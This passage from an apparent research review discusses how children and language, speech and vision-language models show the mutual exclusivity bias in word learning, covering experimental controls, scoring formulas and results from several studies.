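A positive lead means the model answers "bag". The model that uses only reference gets all four cells right. The other two models get the same two cells right and the same two wrong, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, even though only one of them tracks reference.

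The leads can. The reference effect is the average lead when "bag" is right minus the average lead when "box" is right. For the model that uses both, this is

(3.5 − 0.1)/2 − (0.5 − 3.1)/2 = 1.7 + 1.3 = 3.0 nats

The similarity effect is the average lead when "dax" is closer to "bag" minus the average when it is closer to "box":

(3.5 + 0.5)/2 − (−0.1 − 3.1)/2 = 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6 nats

Changing the reference has an effect of 0 in the similarity-only model and 3.0 in the reference-only model, while changing the token has effects of 3.6 and 0. The initial lead of 0.2 cancels out in both calculations. The main advantage over a single ME score is that the two effects are measured separately. In a single score, a stronger effect of vector similarity can mask a correct inference.

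Each item also needs a baseline that drops the first sentence and keeps only "The dax is in the ___", run with both vectors. In the example, a model that uses similarity would have baseline leads of +2.0 and −1.6. Subtracting these from the leads of the model that uses both similarity and reference leaves the contribution of reference alone, which is +1.5 where "bag" is right and −1.5 where "box" is right.

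The subtraction is valid only if similarity has the same effect with and without the context. That may not hold, since BERT's priming weakened as sentences became more informative. A similarity effect of 3.6 nats in the baseline and 1.0 in the full text would suggest that the model relies on the vector mainly when it lacks more useful information. The baseline also shows whether the model responds to the difference between the vectors. If the similarity effect is zero there too, the model may not have detected that difference, which is a real possibility in untied models.

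The four cells still allow some shortcuts. In both texts the new thing comes second, so a model that always picks the last container would show a large reference effect. Half the items should therefore begin with the new thing, as in "The bag holds something new and the box holds a cup". A model that goes by position would then be wrong on half the items, and its reference effect would average to zero.

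A model might also link an unfamiliar token with the word "new". To check, the experimenter can replace "a cup" with "something old". Neither object then has a name, so the model can't exclude one because it is already named. If the model still prefers the container with the new thing, that preference would have to come from the link between the token and "new".

Similarity could also affect the answer through the locations given in the text. If the vector for "dax" resembled that of "cup", a model might look up where the cup is and answer "box". The cosines with "bag" and "box" would not reveal this, so the experimenter should also hold the cosine with "cup" constant or vary it separately. Even an unconfounded reference effect shows only that the answer depends on which container holds the unnamed thing. Interventions on the model's internal vectors could test how it keeps track of that.

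## Children and models that see: is a referent needed?

A child who picks the unfamiliar object as the dax may also be linking a new word with a new thing. In the classic experiment, the object without a name is also new to the child, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the missing name or the novelty mattered. Psychologists have long tried to separate the two. Researchers who train models on pictures have the same problem and have used some similar controls.

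### Why children choose the new object

Bleijlevens and Behne, in *Young Children and Adults Use Reasoning by Exclusion*, distinguish three explanations of how a child shown a car and an unknown object decides which one "dax" names. In the lexical explanation, the child reasons about words: since the car already has a name, "dax" must belong to the other object. In the pragmatic explanation, the child reasons that the speaker would have said "car" if she had meant the car. In the novelty explanation, the child is attracted to new things and attaches the new word directly to the newest one in sight, without excluding the car. All three predict that the child will choose the unknown object.

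Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, dealt with part of this problem by measuring how much infants looked at the unfamiliar object without being prompted. When 17-month-olds saw a familiar object, such as a car, next to an unfamiliar one, such as a phototube, and were told to "look at the dax", they looked at the unfamiliar object more than this baseline. The word therefore affected where they looked, but they might still have responded to it by looking at whatever was newest.

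Other researchers showed children one unknown object beforehand to make it less new. Bleijlevens and Behne recount mixed results from these studies. In one, two-year-olds preferred a new object to unknown ones they had already seen, but the study had no baseline, so this could have been curiosity. A later study accounted for the baseline and found an effect of novelty in its first experiment, but no overall effect in its second, stricter one. In some of these studies, the same voice introduced the old object and later used the new word to ask for an object. A child could then reason that the speaker would have named the old object earlier if she had meant it.

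Bleijlevens and Behne removed that cue. They tested 75 children aged two and three and 112 adults online. Everyone first watched two unknown objects move across the screen to music, for 32 seconds each, with no speaker and no names. Later, a cartoon bear asked for a "modi" or a "toma". In the classic condition, people chose between a known object and one they had not seen before. In the novelty condition, they chose between an object from the music clip and a new one, neither of which had a name.

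Children and adults reliably chose the new object in the classic condition but chose at random in the novelty condition, so novelty alone was not enough to guide their choice. The children also looked longer at the new object only when they could name the other one.

The children's eye movements also suggested that they were excluding the known object. A child who is looking at the unknown object when the bear says "modi" may glance at the car and then look back. A child simply attracted to the new object would have no reason to check the car. From about 2.4 years of age, children made these double checks more often with a new word than with a familiar one, but only in the classic condition. Most adults in that condition likewise gave reasons against the known object rather than for the new one. Bleijlevens and Behne note that a double check fits "not the car, so probably the other one" as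 well as a strict deduction.

The classic task can't separate the lexical explanation from the pragmatic one. But pragmatic cues can be enough, since three-year-olds used what had happened before a bear spoke to work out which of two unnamed objects it meant.

In *Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?* (2024), Brody, Feiman and Aravind propose that children have no built-in tendency towards mutual exclusivity and respond to focus, the emphasis that marks a contrast. Stressing "tea" in "Ann ordered tea" suggests that she could have ordered something else. They tested 106 two-year-olds in three experiments. According to MIT's *Your child, the sophisticated language learner* (2024), a cartoon fox pointed to one of two objects, called it "the blicket", and told the child to point to "the toy". When the fox said "toy" without emphasis, 24% of children treated the two words as names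 for different objects, compared with 89% when the fox stressed it.

The same happened with invented words. Without emphasis, the children took the new word to mean the already named object 71% of the time. With emphasis, they chose the other object 87% of the time.

Baguley, Cahoon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on "Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?"*, re-analysed the data and confirmed the results under several other statistical models. The effects became stronger when they allowed for a few unusually influential participants. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but they tested no new children, so it doesn't show that other children would behave the same way.

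If Brody and colleagues are right, written tests of ME have a problem unrelated to embeddings. "The dax is the ___" doesn't show whether "dax" is emphasized. A child who heard the sentence spoken flatly might well decide that the dax is the dog, so a model that fails to exclude the dog is not clearly doing worse than a child would with the same information. An experimenter could put the contrast into words, for example by writing "the other one is the dax", but that would state part of the answer.

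### Competition between words

Children have objects in front of them, unlike Cacioli's text-only models. In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) studied models that match words with a set of objects, and asked whether mutual exclusivity (ME) comes from how a model learns or from how it chooses. A learner can choose an object for a new word without firmly learning the pairing. Bleijlevens and Behne's adults remembered their choices after five and a half minutes, while the children's memory was above chance but fragile.

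The models represent each word w and each object o as a list of 200 numbers and compare them by cosine. Training raises the cosine of a word and an object that occur together and lowers it for randomly chosen wrong pairs. The wrong pairs can vary the word, the object or both. When they vary the word, the quantity that training reduces is

max(0, 1 − cos(w, o) + cos(w′, o))

where w′ is a wrong word for object o. This reaches zero only when the right word's cosine exceeds the wrong word's by at least 1. Words then compete for each object, which discourages two names for the same thing. When the wrong pairs vary the object, objects compete for each word, which discourages two meanings for the same name.

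Gulordava and colleagues also compared picking the object with the highest cosine to the new word with picking the object for which a speaker would be most likely to use that word. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "book" and "dax", and "dax" has a cosine of 0.2 with both a book and an unknown object. The first method gives a tie. But "book" has a cosine of 0.8 with the book and 0.1 with the unknown object. The second method divides the cosine for "dax" by the total for each object, which gives "dax" a probability of 0.2/1.0 = 0.20 for the book and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the unknown object, so it picks the unknown object. This calculation reflects the pragmatic explanation that a speaker who meant the book would probably have said "book".

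They tried both methods on two kinds of data. One was a set of 620 utterances to children, annotated with the objects present, where each object was only a symbol. The other was about 30,000 captioned photographs, with dogs held back to serve as the novel object. The models chose the novel object for a novel word at these rates, in percent:

| What competes in training | Symbols, by cosine | Symbols, by inference | Photos, by cosine | Photos, by inference |
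|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 37 | 80 | 44 | 59 |
| Words only | 67 | 78 | 54 | 54 |
| Both | 87 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| (Guessing) | 33 | 33 | 45 | 45 |

The first row matters most for the argument about referents. These models had a set of objects throughout, but performed at about chance when they chose by cosine. To do better, they needed competition between words, either in training or in the choice itself. This is consistent with an earlier result by Gandhi and Lake. According to Gulordava and colleagues, the standard networks in that study tended to link new inputs with frequent, familiar outputs.

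Gulordava and colleagues let the novel words appear as wrong answers during training, because the vectors for these words would otherwise have stayed at their random starting values. When "dax" serves as a wrong word for a book, training pushes its vector away from the book's. The same happens with the other familiar objects, so before the test begins, the model has already learned that "dax" names none of them. This helps explain why choosing by cosine worked in the second and third rows.

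### When a new word lands near new pictures

Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) recognised this problem in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*. If the novel words are left out of training, a mutual exclusivity test compares learned vectors with random ones, and if they are included, they are no longer novel. Nortje and colleagues used recorded speech instead. A network that turns sound into a vector can process any recording, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a vector for the new word.

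Their model, MATTNET, has one network for sound and one for pictures. It multiplies the word's vector by the vector for each part of a picture and takes the highest result as the score. Training pushed this score towards 100 for matching pairs and towards 0 for mismatched ones, using 13 familiar classes such as "clock", "elephant" and "horse". They kept another 20 classes, such as "guitar", for the test. The model had four versions, depending on whether the sound network and the picture network had each been trained beforehand.

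The controls are as useful as the main test. Their results, across the four versions, were:

| Pictures | Spoken word | Choice counted | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant and guitar | "guitar" | Guitar | 56–60 |
| Two novel objects | Name of one of them | The named object | 49–51 |
| Elephant and guitar | "ball" | Guitar | 53–59 |
| Elephant and guitar | "elephant" | Elephant | 70–87 |

The first row is the ME test. The second shows that the models had not already learned the novel names, for instance from guitars in the background of training photographs. One version scored slightly above chance in this row, but not by enough to account for its ME score. In the third row, the models chose the guitar even though the word was "ball", as ME predicts when the elephant already has a name. The last row rules out a general preference for new pictures. The effect was real but small, and for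 the version whose only previous training was on sound, the ME score did not differ significantly from the score with two novel objects.

Nortje and colleagues then compared the scores of different word-picture pairs. Matching familiar pairs scored highest, and familiar words with the wrong familiar pictures scored lowest. Novel words scored in between, and higher with novel pictures than with familiar ones, whether or not the novel picture matched the word. The model had learned to push the familiar classes apart, and the novel words and pictures ended up closer to one another.

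Oneață, Nortje and colleagues (2025), in *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, built a stronger model and examined this arrangement in more detail. Training spread the familiar classes far apart and made each one compact. The novel classes lay between them and overlapped. The novel examples as a whole had lower variance than the familiar ones, but each novel class had higher variance than a typical familiar class.

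The new models recognised familiar words almost perfectly, at 98.5% or better, and the English, French and Dutch versions scored 66% to 68% on the ME test. Oneață and colleagues also trained models on two languages at once, because bilingual children, who often hear two names for the same thing, tend to show weaker ME. Adding a second language lowered the score in five of six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.8 points, and raised it by 1.8 points in the sixth. The standard errors are about one to two points, so this is only suggestive. The familiar pictures sat closer together in the bilingual models, which may have made novel things easier to confuse with them. But the researchers caution that the spread among pictures can't fully explain results that depend on comparing pictures with sounds.

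### Is this mutual exclusivity or similarity?

These models choose a referent by similarity, picking the picture whose vectors best match the word's, and they have no other process that could reach the ME answer. The similarity has a better basis than in Cacioli's nonce-token test, however, because the networks computed the vectors from a recording and a photograph after learning from other words.

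Similarity can also override ME. With a picture of a boat and a picture of a bus, MATTNET chose the boat for the word "bus" 91% of the time. "Bus" and "boat" start with the same consonant, and their sound vectors are close. MATTNET made the same kind of error with other pairs, such as "cake" and "cat". Sound can't explain every failure, though, because MATTNET also chose the elephant for "nautilus", and the sound vectors of those two words are quite different.

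The geometry looks more like the novelty explanation than like exclusion, since new words fall near new pictures and no step uses the fact that the elephant already has a name. But names still had an indirect effect, because training on named pictures created the arrangement. Bleijlevens and Behne's novelty condition would help separate the two explanations. The test with two novel pictures is not equivalent, because neither picture was more familiar than the other. A researcher could repeatedly show the model one class of objects without names, then test whether it places a new word nearer that class or a completely new one. Neither class would have a name, so placing the word nearer the completely new one would show that the model is responding to novelty.

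Some versions of MATTNET partly separate exposure from naming. Their image network was first trained without labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes guitars, so a guitar was new mainly as something that might have a spoken name. These versions showed stronger ME than those without this visual training, which fits poorly with a pure preference for unseen things. However, the familiar classes appeared repeatedly in later training, so exposure and naming were still confounded.

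### Larger models with pictures

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, have learned far more names than MATTNET. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, showed such models computer-generated rooms containing everyday objects and one of 64 specially designed shapes, and asked "Where is the dax?" They counted only trials in which the model had correctly located the familiar objects. The score was

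ME = (N − K) / (N + K)

where N is the rate at which the model assigned the new word to the new object and K the rate at which it assigned it to a familiar one. The score runs from −1 to 1.

With one familiar object, the best of six models, CogVLM, scored 0.472, and three models scored below zero. Adding a second familiar object lowered the average score by 0.464. Thai and colleagues interpret this as a sharp drop in mutual exclusivity, but part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated, since random guessing scores 0 with two objects and (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33, with three.

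The scores are easier to read as the share of choices that went to the new object, which is (1 + ME)/2. CogVLM chose it 74% of the time with one familiar object and 53% with two, where guessing would give 50% and 33%. All six models averaged 55% and 31%. So CogVLM showed ME in both settings, but the average was close to guessing.

These figures leave out trials in which a model marked no object. This omission matters most for Gemini 2.0, which gave no location for the new object in nearly 90% of cases. Thai and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages made-up answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most were built to locate things a user names, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

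Every model improved when the text listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list implies that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, a cue roughly like the one emphasis gives a child. Exclusion could not distinguish between two new objects, but a written description of the objects' positions reduced wrong choices between them. The models could use language to find a referent in a picture more readily than they could infer it from an object's lack of a known name.

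Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested the other side of ME, the reluctance to accept a second name for an object. They made pictures of 30 known objects, 30 hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 completely invented things. They gave each a nonce name, calling a chair a "blomwich", for example, and asked five models to label an altered picture of it. All five used the nonce name least often for known objects. Most of them used it more often for hybrids, and more often still for invented things.

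Recent mention alone can't explain that order, because the text had just supplied the nonce name in every case. Tür and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the nonce names with those of ordinary names in the three models that allowed it. But competition from a well-learned name would produce the same order. A model may produce "chair" because that is a very probable label for a chair, without inferring that a chair can't also be a blomwich. The text also gave the model the new name, so the model was not choosing by exclusion.

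The models also extended names too freely. Tür and colleagues asked one of them, Qwen2-VL, whether two completely different objects could share a nonce name. In 30% of cases it gave a 6 on a scale where 7 meant strong agreement, most often when the second object was an invented one. This resembles MATTNET's matching of "ball" with a guitar, since both models applied a new name to new objects in general, including the wrong ones.

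### Does mutual exclusivity need referents?

Cacioli argues that ME probably needs referents because models with objects to choose from have shown ME, while the text-only models did not. Cacioli also draws on Bayesian accounts of word learning, in which a learner weighs hypotheses about which of several things a word refers to, and says that a text-only model has no such set of things.

As Cacioli acknowledges, this evidence comes from comparing separate studies. The models differ in much more than whether they have referents. MATTNET learned to match the right word with the right picture and reject wrong ones, whereas Cacioli's models learned to predict the next word. Words also compete in next-word prediction, but for a place in a sentence rather than for an object. Calling an animal a dog in one sentence is no reason to avoid the word in the next. The tests differ too, since one involves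 choosing a picture and the other compares two words.

The studies with referents already show that referents are not enough. Gulordava and colleagues' models performed near chance without competition between words, and most of the MEBench models did little better even with pictures of every option. A model also does not need to see, since Gulordava and colleagues got their highest scores with objects that were only symbols. What Cacioli calls grounding may therefore consist only of a separate list of candidates and some pressure against giving one candidate two names.

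A model could in principle learn from text alone both to eliminate candidates and to keep track of who has what. Small transformers have learned to eliminate letters already in use, in an algebra where the letters referred to nothing outside the text. Large text-only models can keep track of who has what, but Cacioli's small models may not have been able to. The comparison should therefore include both large and small text-only models, tested with the controls that Nortje and colleagues used.

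None of these studies trained the same model with and without referents, which would be the most direct test. A researcher could train three copies of one network on the same speech to children. The first would get only the words, the second would also get a list of symbols for the objects present, and the third would get the same lists shuffled among the sentences. If only the second copy showed ME on the same written test, the link between words and referents would explain the result, since the third copy would have had just as many extra symbols. A fourth copy, trained with photographs instead of symbols, would show whether seeing the objects adds anything.
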